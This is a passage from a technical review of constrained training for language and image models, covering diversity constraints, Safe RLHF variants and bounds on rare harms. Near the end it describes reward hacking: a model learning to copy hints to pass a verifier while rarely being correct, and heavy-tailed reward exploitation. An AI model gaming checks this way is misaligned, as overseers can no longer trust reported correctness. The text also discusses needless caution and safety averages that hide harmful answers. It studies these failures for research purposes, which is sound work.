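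In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used TarFlow, an image model that draws animal faces. When they asked for wildlife, about 36% of the pictures showed lions and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. They constrained lions, tigers, foxes, wolves, cheetahs and leopards to have equal shares, with another AI model labelling the pictures. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. However, about 8% of the pictures now showed animals outside the wildlife class. These pictures also violate the constraints, because the six shares have to add up to 1. If the total variation distance counts them as a seventh category, they account for about 0.08 of the remaining 0.101. Some pictures also blended several animals, and the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 15.9 to 21.0, where lower is better.

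Some loss of quality is unsurprising because foxes and wolves must rise from under 7% of the pictures to a third. The I-projection therefore makes each of their pictures about five times as likely on average, including the bad ones. The training method also mattered, as the reward loss kept the image model close to its starting point but did not reduce the violation.

The constraints restore variety only in the features they specify. If the original model draws nearly the same fox every time it draws one, a model constrained to draw foxes more often will still draw nearly the same fox. Similarly, the protein constraints don't distinguish between two folds with the same amounts of helix and strand. Requiring a minimum entropy would cover every feature at once, but no finite list of averages can express that requirement.

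If a developer starts from a model that has lost its diversity in reward training, constraints on its outputs will amplify whatever rare alternatives remain. It makes more sense to start from the model before reward training and to require both correctness and the desired share of each kind of output at the same time.

### Spreading probability over all correct answers

Often nobody can list the features in advance. For example, a mathematician who wants many different proofs may not know how they will differ. One approach is to keep the filtered model as the target and change how training measures the distance to it. Reverse KL is infinite for this target. Forward KL is finite, but minimising it allows many mistakes if they help the model cover all the correct answers.

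Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. In training, an answer x receives the score

[(p*(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1]/(1 − α),

where p* is the filtered model. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the model gives only a sixteenth as often as it should scores 9.3, while a wrong answer scores −1.3. At α = 0.999 the same two answers score 2.8 and −1,000. A low α therefore puts more weight on recovering neglected answers, and a high α on avoiding errors.

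On the Lean problems, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method and still improved pass@1 considerably over the base model. With α = 0.999, pass@1 was about as high as with ordinary reinforcement learning. No setting was best on both measures. Kruszewski and colleagues tested one base model on one kind of task, and at low α they had to cap the scores to keep training stable. They conclude that the divergence causes the loss of diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum with either direction of KL. Both can be right, because the direction affects the path of training and the solution reached by a model that isn't flexible enough to reach that optimum.

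GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z that the base model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every other good answer x with

r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(x)).

With this reward, the tilt multiplies a(x) by exp(reward/β), so a(x) cancels and all good answers become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often.

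Giving every correct text the same probability is a strange goal for longer texts. A proof with a redundant line added is still correct, and padded proofs far outnumber concise ones, so a model that met this goal would mostly produce padding. Training probably doesn't reach this extreme, because it only adjusts the probabilities of texts that the current model samples. On a creative question-answering task, one version of MARA gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. But GX-Chen and colleagues also measured variation in meaning separately, and found that it was lower than in the untrained model. On one drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they fell into fewer structurally separate groups.

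Sinha and colleagues avoid the padding problem by grouping outputs that lead to the same outcome. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each output by the share of the current batch with that outcome, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. At the stable point of training, the model produces each outcome in proportion to its reward, so all correct outcomes become equally common. As with Khalifa and colleagues' training method, the average adjusted reward is essentially the same whatever the model does, and the adjustment acts only through the direction of each update.

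HypoSpace is a benchmark of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all of them known. Samples from a model trained with GRPO included 16% of the valid solutions on puzzles about causes, 32% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and 10% on genetic interactions. With inverse probability scaling, the figures were 44%, 90% and 61%.

The method needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same, and this rule plays part of the role that a list of features plays in moment constraints. In a further experiment, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded destinations, one by 35 routes and the other by seven. After ordinary training, the agent almost always went to the first destination. With the new method it kept going to both, but it still settled on a few routes to each. The rule also has to be easy to apply. Checking whether two routes end in the same place is simple, but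 deciding whether two proofs use the same idea is much harder.

### Rewards for sets of answers

Inverse probability scaling already scores an answer by comparing it with others in the batch. A more direct method, pass@k training, gives a whole set of k answers a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability q, the average reward is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises with q at the rate k(1 − q)^(k−1). With k = 16, this rate is about 12 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, but 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on the hard problems. In the Lean experiments, pass@k training improved coverage but left pass@1 largely unchanged.

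Pass@k training protects coverage but doesn't require variety among correct answers, because a model that always gives the same correct answer still earns the full reward. To require variety, the reward for a set of answers must depend on how they differ from each other.

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) compute such a reward from the share of outputs in each category. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems in any of five natural languages and programming problems in any of five programming languages. After initial training, the model used the five languages about equally often. Training on correctness alone then moved it mostly to Chinese on a set of school mathematics problems, to Spanish on a set of competition problems and to Python for programming. Python is one of the model's best programming languages, so that shift may reflect skill. It's harder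 to see why skill would favour different languages for the two sets of mathematics problems, and it seems at least as likely that training amplified a small early lead.

In the simplest version of the method, an answer's score is the target share for its language minus that language's actual share among the answers to the same problem. Suppose the target is 20% for each language, and 12 of 16 answers are in Chinese, two in English, one in Spanish and one in Hindi. Each Chinese answer scores −0.55 and the Spanish one 0.14. Another version, based on forward KL, divides the target share by the actual share and subtracts 1. Each Chinese answer then scores −0.73 and the Spanish one 2.2, so this version pushes much harder toward the rare language. The developer chooses a weight for this score and adds it to the reward for correctness. These targets are per-prompt moment constraints. The simplest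 version follows the slope of the same squared violation that the relax loss penalises.

All versions came close to equal shares but lost some accuracy. The figures below are the share of problems solved in one try. The range covers medians for different versions and for two sets of targets, one of which excluded two of the five languages.

| Problems | Correctness alone | With target shares |
|---|---|---|
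| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

Part of this loss in accuracy follows from the developer's requirement, since a model that has to write in its weaker languages will make more mistakes. Kulkarni and colleagues can't say how large that part is, because each trained model also determined which problems it answered in which language.

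The method can't bring back a language the model has stopped using. In the example no answer was in French, so no French answer could earn the reward for being rare. If all 16 answers are in Chinese, they all get the same score for language. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the language score then has no effect on the update. In some runs, a language with a positive target share fell below 2% of answers. The initial training made this less likely but didn't prevent it. Without that training, the model wrote almost all its mathematics in English and almost all its programs in Python, so there would have been few answers in other languages to reward.

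## Safety limits on averages and on every output

Some methods for making chatbots safer already rely on a moment constraint. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that keeps helpfulness and harm apart. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. One network learns a reward r(x) from the first set of judgements, and another learns a cost c(x) from the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Training then aims to

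maximise E r(x) − β KL(π‖a) subject to E c(x) ≤ τ,

where the averages run over prompts as well as answers, and the limit τ is often 0.

Without the limit, the optimum is the reward tilt p_β, and the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖p_β). Adding the limit therefore makes the solution the I-projection of p_β onto the models whose average cost is at most τ:

π(x) ∝ a(x) exp((r(x) − λc(x))/β),

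normalised separately for each prompt. The constraint is pooled, so all prompts share one multiplier λ. As with any inequality constraint, λ is zero if p_β already meets the limit, and otherwise the average cost is exactly τ. The multiplier is then the price of harm, the amount of the objective that the model gives up for each further unit by which the limit falls.

### Finding the price of harm

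Safe RLHF uses a primal-dual method, which adjusts the model and the penalty weight λ together, and this can make both oscillate. λ rises as long as measured harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm reaches the limit. The model keeps adapting to a λ that is now too high, and harm falls well below the limit. λ then falls, and harm rises again. The KL penalty dampens these swings, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the process need not converge, even though the underlying problem is convex.

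Their remedy is to find λ before training the model at all. The best λ minimises

D(λ) = β E_prompt log E_{x∼a} exp((r(x) − λ(c(x) − τ))/β)

over λ ≥ 0. This function is convex and depends only on how the base model's answers score, so a developer can estimate it from a fixed sample. Huang and colleagues used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained the model once, with r(x) − λc(x) as the reward.

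They also state the limit as a required improvement over the base model, because people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt don't show whether both are harmful or neither is. Adding the same constant to the costs of all answers to one prompt would leave every comparison unchanged, but the constant cancels when the developer takes the difference between the new model's cost and the base model's.

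If the learned scores are slightly wrong, the optimal distribution misses the required improvement by an amount proportional to the error in the safety score. Huang and colleagues tested the method on the language model Alpaca-7B with eight targets. The trained models improved by about as much as the calculation predicted and nearly met the constraints. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method also gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the alternatives they tried, including Safe RLHF.

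The calculation assumes that the network can represent the tilt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, drop this assumption. They start from the one-shot solution, then run several rounds of measuring the trained model's safety score, adjusting λ and training again. They prove that the gap between the result and the ideal solution shrinks to zero with ν, a measure of the network's worst-case error in representing a distribution. On two preference datasets, the extra rounds improved constraint satisfaction.

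The proof gives only a weak guarantee, because ν has to cover every possible distribution. One of these is the base model restricted to texts with an even hash. A network that can't compute the hash puts about half of its probability on texts with an odd hash, so ν is at least about 1, and the bound is as large as the scores. In practice, probably only distributions near the solution matter, but the theorem doesn't establish how well a network represents those.

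### How an average can hide harm

A perfect solution to this problem can still be unsafe. Suppose a model gives harmless answers with a cost of −1 to 90% of prompts and harmful answers with a cost of +5 to the other 10%. The average cost is −0.4, so the model meets a limit of 0. If the harmless answers had a cost of −10 instead, the model could give harmful answers to two thirds of all prompts and still meet the limit.

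A limit on the average harm score allows safe answers to offset harmful ones, and the I-projection, the closest model that meets the limit, can keep many harmful answers as a result. Suppose 30% of prompts ask for something dangerous. The original model answers 90% of these harmfully, which scores +5, and refuses the rest, which scores −3. It answers 90% of the harmless prompts usefully, which scores −1, and the rest with needless caution, which scores −3. The average score is 0.42. The closest model with an average of 0 still gives harmful answers to 74% of the dangerous prompts. It also gives needlessly cautious answers to 12.9% of the harmless prompts, up from 10%, because these answers lower the average.

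Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In one experiment, they chose prompts for which a model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the answers safer. In another set of runs with Alpaca-7B, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe when Safe RLHF training ended.

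A reported average can hide the same problem. The model that Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) chose as their best in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* had an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70, against a limit of 0. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the answers had a positive cost.

### Changing the feature

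Peng and colleagues replace the cost with max(c(x), 0), which is zero for every harmless answer, and require its average to be zero. This is still a moment constraint, but on a different feature. Since max(c(x), 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost. The constraint is therefore also pointwise, which is why they present it as a move from limits on the average to limits on every answer, and the finite tilts approach the filtered model as the multiplier grows. The original limit failed because its feature let harmless answers offset harmful ones, not because it used an average.

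The new feature also removes the reward for needless caution. In the example with dangerous and harmless prompts, both answers to a harmless prompt now score zero, so the I-projection doesn't change their probabilities. A developer who can't require the average of max(c(x), 0) to be zero can set a small positive limit. A limit of 0.05 would reduce the share of dangerous prompts that get harmful answers from 90% to 3.3%.

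In their algorithm, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the multiplier only rises, up to a fixed maximum. The table shows their results with a limit of 0. SACPO is another method that limits the average cost. The column of GPT-4o judgements covers a different, mostly riskier set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
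| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest in every comparison, and its average reward was slightly higher than that of the starting models. But compensation does not explain all of the difference in safety. SACPO's Llama model exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 4.12. Peng and colleagues regard the comparison with Safe RLHF as isolating the effect of RePO's new feature, but for Llama they also trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. In the same runs, they kept Safe RLHF's multiplier from falling below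 1, which may be why its average cost ended so far under the limit. The runs that track unsafe answers during training are more direct evidence of compensation, because they show unsafe answers remaining while the average cost meets its limit.

### Are limits on every answer too brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately keep the limit on the average. They argue that enforcing safety for each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, and that training against the largest violation is brittle. Their method, CS-RLHF, takes the average first and rectifies it afterwards, maximising

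E r(x) − λ max(E c(x) − τ, 0)

with a fixed λ, plus the usual KL penalty. This avoids the chase between model and multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit can gain the model at most R in average reward. At the optimum, the violation is therefore at most R/λ. With R = 10, keeping it below 0.01 would take a λ of 1,000, but in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value that doesn't come from this bound.

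The objection to worst-case training doesn't really apply to RePO, which averages the violations in a batch and never searches for the largest one. However, a zero limit has another weakness, because Smith and colleagues found that rare events are hard to make rarer through training. Since a zero limit applies to every answer, it also rules out those wrongly scored as unsafe, whereas a limit on the average makes them somewhat less likely. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the model tells them to call a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model scores this answer as unsafe.

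Harmless answers also offset harmful ones less in CS-RLHF than its formula suggests, because it uses a different cost. Its cost model is a classifier trained on absolute labels of harmful and harmless, with scores from 0 to 1. A harmless answer can't score below zero, so it can't cancel out a harmful answer's score. If the average is at most 0.02, at most 4% of answers can score 0.5 or more. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, but the method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from this result which change helped.

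RePO and CS-RLHF thus end up with similar features despite starting from opposite positions. A limit on the share of harmful answers, using a feature that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones, would serve both purposes if the developer can choose a tolerable rate. However, it would still let harmless answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of all prompts may do so every time for one kind of prompt. If attackers find out which kind, they will send it far more often than ordinary users do.

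### Limits that hold with high confidence

A model trained on a finite sample can seem to meet its limit when it doesn't. Thomas and colleagues proposed the Seldonian framework for this problem in 2019. An algorithm in this framework must keep the probability of returning an unacceptable model below a level δ that the user chooses, and it may decline to return any model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply this framework to Safe RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, and call their method HC-RLHF.

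1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Run the trained model on the reserved prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the original limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

With m reserved prompts, the bound is the sample average plus a margin of t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. For costs that vary as widely as those of Liu and colleagues' model, the margin with 4,000 prompts is about 0.34. A model with an average of −0.58 would pass even if half of its answers were harmful, because the test limits only the average. Applying the same test to the share of harmful answers would be more useful, though verifying a low limit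 would take many samples.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unacceptable model, but a returned model may still be less than 90% likely to be acceptable. If training almost always produces models just over the limit, up to 10% of these may pass the test by luck, and they could then make up most of the models the procedure returns.

Three further conditions apply. The sample average has to be approximately normal, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. The prompts have to come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries can undermine this. Finally, a limit of 0 has to mark the border between harmful and harmless answers. They train their cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, without Safe RLHF's extra terms for absolute labels, so nothing in its training sets that border at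 zero.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the three models tested, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 10%. In single runs with Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

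### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A developer who worries about the worst answers can limit the entire distribution of costs. One such limit, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that for every threshold t, the model's cost c(x) exceeds t no more often than the base model's does. This is an ordinary moment constraint on the feature 1(c(x) > t), with one such constraint for each threshold, like those that fix a distribution of text lengths.

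Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, train models with a relaxed version called RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance). RAD sorts each model's answers by cost, compares the two models rank by rank, and requires the average reduction in cost to be at least κ. The average can give more weight to the highest-cost answers.

The relaxation is weaker than it appears because it ignores the ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose the base model's costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each a quarter of the time. A model whose costs are 0 half the time and 3 half the time achieves an average reduction of 0.25, since the second-lowest quarter of its costs falls from 1 to 0. Yet its average cost is the same as before, and it produces the worst outcome twice as often. A model whose costs are 1 half the time and 2 half the time also achieves a reduction of 0.25, but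 mixing the two models equally gives back the base distribution, with no reduction. RAD's requirement therefore fails the mixture test, which true dominance passes.

Chittepu and colleagues state that the weighted average of the costs is guaranteed to fall by κ only if the new model is no worse at any rank that has nonzero weight. They say violations of this condition typically approach zero as training converges.

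If the aim is to limit the worst answers, a single moment constraint can do it. For any threshold t, the average cost of the worst 10% of answers is at most

t + 10 · E max(c(x) − t, 0),

because the worst tenth can't contain more excess cost than all the answers together. With t = 0, this is the feature used in RePO. Keeping its average below 0.05 therefore also keeps the average cost of the worst tenth of answers below 0.5.

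In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of RAD. Five versions were safer than Safe RLHF. The two that were not either weighted all ranks equally or concentrated on a single rank. The safest version put all its weight on the highest-cost answers. It was safer than Safe RLHF despite having a higher average cost, which is further evidence that the average is the wrong thing to limit, but it was also less helpful. Three other versions reached 96% while staying about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

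On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated most RAD versions' answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's more often than it rated them more harmful, but the margins were modest. In one of the clearest results, the RAD version won 30% of comparisons and lost 21%, and the rest were ties. For several versions, the results varied across three training runs by more than the margin.

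### Choosing the multiplier after training

Because the safe distribution is a tilt, a developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply the multiplier when generating answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) presents one such method, LARA. It estimates λ by binary search, using the base model's answers to a small set of prompts. The search works because the average cost under the tilt never rises as λ grows. LARA then draws several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r(x) − λc(x), a procedure known as best-of-N. If the limit changes, the developer repeats the search without retraining anything.

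Chittepu and colleagues say that for methods that choose among whole answers, λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem. Strictly, this is true only of a program that samples from the tilt. Best-of-N always takes the highest score, so its average cost also depends on how many answers it draws. In their tests on two three-billion-parameter models, best-of-N still just met the limit at the calibrated λ. For methods that steer each token, they call λ a heuristic, since the exact tilt would require the average weight of all possible continuations.

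They also prove that the estimate of λ is close to the true value when the sample is large enough, but the bound is too loose to help choose a sample size. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers values of λ up to 2, the bound requires almost 700 billion answers per prompt to bring just one of its error terms below 0.1.

LARA with best-of-N gave the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which does change the model, did better. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the main evaluation.

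### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods limit a harm that somebody has named and learned to measure. A constraint can also affect harms that are on nobody's list, including a constraint that has nothing to do with safety. The I-projection gives a strong assurance here. When a developer raises the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50%, no text becomes more than 6.76 times as likely. Adding up the texts that make up any event H gives

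p(H) ≤ 6.76 · a(H).

If the base model produces some dangerous text once in a million outputs, the new model produces it fewer than seven times in a million, even if nobody has identified the text.

How much probabilities change depends on the constraint. A filtered model that keeps 95% of the base model's outputs raises the probability of any output by at most 5.3%. Rewards can change probabilities much more. With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward changes the relative probability of two texts by a factor of about 22,000.

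A small KL divergence gives a much weaker assurance. Suppose all we know about a model q is that it lies within 0.65 nats of the base model. If the base gives H a probability of ε and q gives it h, then

h log(h/ε) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 0.65,

because reducing every text to a yes or no for H can't increase the divergence. For ε of one in a million, h can be as high as 6.4%. The divergence is an average over the model's outputs, so a model can spend its whole allowance on one rare event. At 13.8 nats, the bound disappears and q could produce the dangerous text every time.

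It helps to know that the model meets the constraint, because the Pythagorean identity then gives its divergence from the I-projection. This equals the model's divergence from the base model in excess of the minimum, here 0.647 nats. Applying the same inequality with the I-projection in place of the base model gives the following limits.

| What the developer knows | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million event |
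|---|---|
| The model is the exact I-projection | 6.8 in a million |
| It meets the constraint with 0.001 nats of excess | 340 in a million |
| It meets the constraint with 0.01 nats of excess | 0.21% |
| It meets the constraint with 0.1 nats of excess | 1.5% |
| It is within 0.65 nats of the base model | 6.4% |

A trained network is never the exact I-projection, and sample-based estimates of its divergence are rarely accurate to a thousandth of a nat. An event whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds less than 0.0005 nats to the divergence, which is too little for most such estimates to detect. There is no reason to expect training to avoid such changes, because updates that alter one behaviour also alter others, as happened with the professions that Smith and colleagues left out of their training.

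A developer can recover much of the stronger assurance by checking individual texts, because q(x)/a(x) is easy to compute for any text with a language model. Suppose none of 10,000 samples from the trained model has a ratio above 20. Then, with 95% confidence, the trained model's total probability of producing texts above that ratio is at most 0.03%. The rate of the dangerous text is therefore at most 320 in a million, with at most 20 from texts at or below that ratio and at most 300 from texts above it.

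The program could also compute the ratio for every text it generates and discard any text above 20. If it discards 1% of them, the rate is at most 20/0.99, or about 20.2 in a million, however badly the training went. This requires one extra pass through the base model for each output. It works best for short texts and small changes from the base model, because small differences at each token add up, so a long text can exceed the limit even when nothing is wrong with it.

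All of these limits are multiples of the base model's rate. If a prompt gets the base model to produce something dangerous half the time, a limit of 6.76 times that rate allows the new model to do it every time.

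## When the measured feature is not the property intended

A developer who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women needs a program to label each biography as about a woman or not, and the constraint applies to those labels. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, set their sports feature to 1 whenever a classifier labels a text as about sports, even if the label is wrong.

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the biographies of women and mistakenly flags 2% of the others. The base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, so the classifier flags 0.074 × 0.95 + 0.926 × 0.02, or 8.9%, of its output. To raise the flagged share to 50%, the exponential tilt makes each flagged text 5.63 times as likely and each unflagged text 0.55 times as likely.

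| Biographies | Base model | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Of women, flagged | 7.0% | 39.6% |
| Of others, flagged by mistake | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Of women, missed | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Of others, not flagged | 90.7% | 49.8% |

The true share of women is therefore only about 40%. The tilt multiplies mistaken and correct verdicts by the same factor.

Adjusting the target for the classifier's original error rates makes this worse. At those rates, a model that wrote about women half the time would have 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 2%, or 48.5%, of its output flagged, so the developer might lower the target to 48.5%. The true share would then be 38.6%, because the tilt makes mistakenly flagged texts more common. In the new model, the classifier flags 17% of the biographies that aren't about women, up from 2%.

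The tilt preserves the share of women among flagged texts (79.1%) and among the rest (0.4%). A developer can estimate both figures by having people label samples from each group. If f is the flagged share, the true share of women is 0.791f + 0.004(1 − f), which equals one half when f is 63%. With that target, the divergence from the base model is 0.90 nats, compared with 0.65 for a perfect classifier. No target can bring the true share above 79.1%, even if every output is flagged.

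A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to the error in a measured share because, as *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) explains, that error depends on the accuracy for each class separately. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each of two classes measures a true share of 50% correctly, because its mistakes cancel out, but it measures a true share of 10% as 18%. Testing a classifier on balanced data can therefore make it look better than it is.

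### Can training exploit the classifier's mistakes?

The exact tilt makes the classifier's existing mistakes more common, but it can't concentrate on the worst ones, because no text becomes more than 5.63 times as likely.

Maximising the classifier's verdict as a reward gives no such protection. Without a KL penalty, a model that writes only texts the classifier wrongly flags scores as well as one that writes only about women. With a graded score, a small KL coefficient β magnifies small scoring errors. If a good biography of a woman scores 0.970 and a string of feminine pronouns scores 0.999, β = 0.001 multiplies the string's probability relative to the biography's by about four trillion. A constraint on the average score with a multiplier of 2.5 would multiply it by 1.08.

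*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image models, notes that a proxy reward does this kind of damage only where it ranks two outputs in the wrong order. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't rank accepted outputs against each other, so the KL-regularised optimum keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

Training may break the link between the measured feature and the intended property. The clearest evidence comes from training on rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer passed an automatic check if its last two digits were right. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong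 answers that pass the check and 40% answers that fail it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

If the model began with the same mixture as its training examples, the filtered model would have been right half the time. The check accepts correct answers and copied hints equally, so the shift from one to the other must come from how the network learns. Moya and colleagues attribute it to the parameters shared by all outputs. An update that makes accepted answers more likely can help the wrong ones more than the right ones, and as the wrong ones become more common, they have more influence on the next update. The starting mixture also matters. In small simulated problems, correctness improved throughout the run when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning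 at 50%.

A distributional constraint should reduce this pressure because it stops pushing the model once half of the output is flagged. Until then, though, its updates can go wrong in the same way. Smith and colleagues' animal pictures may be an example. Some of them blended several animals, and the AI model that labelled them could have counted a blend of fox and wolf toward one of the shares. Smith and colleagues don't report whether these pictures were mislabelled, so this is a guess.

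The KL divergence limits the possible damage only loosely. If exactly half of a model's output is flagged, any divergence above the minimum needed for this comes from changes within the flagged and unflagged groups. An extra 0.1 nats could reduce the share of women among the flagged texts from 79% to 51%. The true share of women in all output would then be about 25%, while the classifier still flagged 50%.

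More measurements with the same classifier can't reveal whether the feature it measures is the property intended. Moya and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards, showing that a complete record of training, with every output and verdict, looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. Someone has to check some outputs independently. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used such checks to lower the probability of known mistakes, after removing the part of each correction that would have slowed the growth in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

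For the biographies, this means labelling samples from both the base model and the trained model, then adjusting the flagged target and training again if necessary.

### Features without a useful upper bound

A different problem arises with features that can take very large values, such as the scores of some reward models. Suppose that, for every t above 1, a fraction 1/t² of the base model's outputs score above t. The average score is then 2, and a developer requires an average of 3. One way to meet this requirement is to replace a small share of the outputs with ones that score above some high threshold, keeping the base model's relative probabilities among them.

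| Threshold | Share of outputs replaced | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.51% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.000006 |

Every model in the table meets the constraint, and a higher threshold always brings the model closer to the base. The divergence can get arbitrarily close to zero but can't reach it, because only the base model has zero divergence, and its average of 2 doesn't meet the constraint. So there is no closest compliant model, and therefore no I-projection.

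This happens whenever the feature has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. Z(λ) is then infinite for every positive λ. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) proves that the greatest lower bound on the divergence still equals the least upper bound of the dual objective g(λ), even if no multiplier meets the constraint. Here both bounds equal g(0), which is zero. Similarly, in Jaynes's original problem, a maximum entropy distribution under moment constraints need not exist, as *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* notes.

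Because there are only finitely many texts, every feature has a maximum, so an I-projection exists, but it may be useless. If the score in the example is capped at one million, the closest model that meets the constraint is less than 0.00002 nats from the base model. It writes almost exactly what the base model writes and meets the constraint through extremely rare outputs with enormous scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It treats the learned reward as the sum of an output's real usefulness and an error. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the error causes the heavy tail and usefulness has a light one, such models are no more useful than the base model. If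 both have light tails and are independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal model more and more useful.

The theorem shows that bad models with high rewards exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked roughly normal, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that a seven-billion-parameter reward model would score unusually highly. The best one was so unlikely under the base language model that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The reward models they tested therefore didn't seem to allow the high rewards at low divergence that the theorem describes.

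Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later produced this failure in practice in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They gave a reward model heavier tails by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. As KL-regularised training moved the model away from its starting point, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They also trained a model to attack a reward model directly with sequences of tokens that didn't have to make sense. There the heavy tail appeared without the scores being altered, and an outside reward model's score again rose and then fell.

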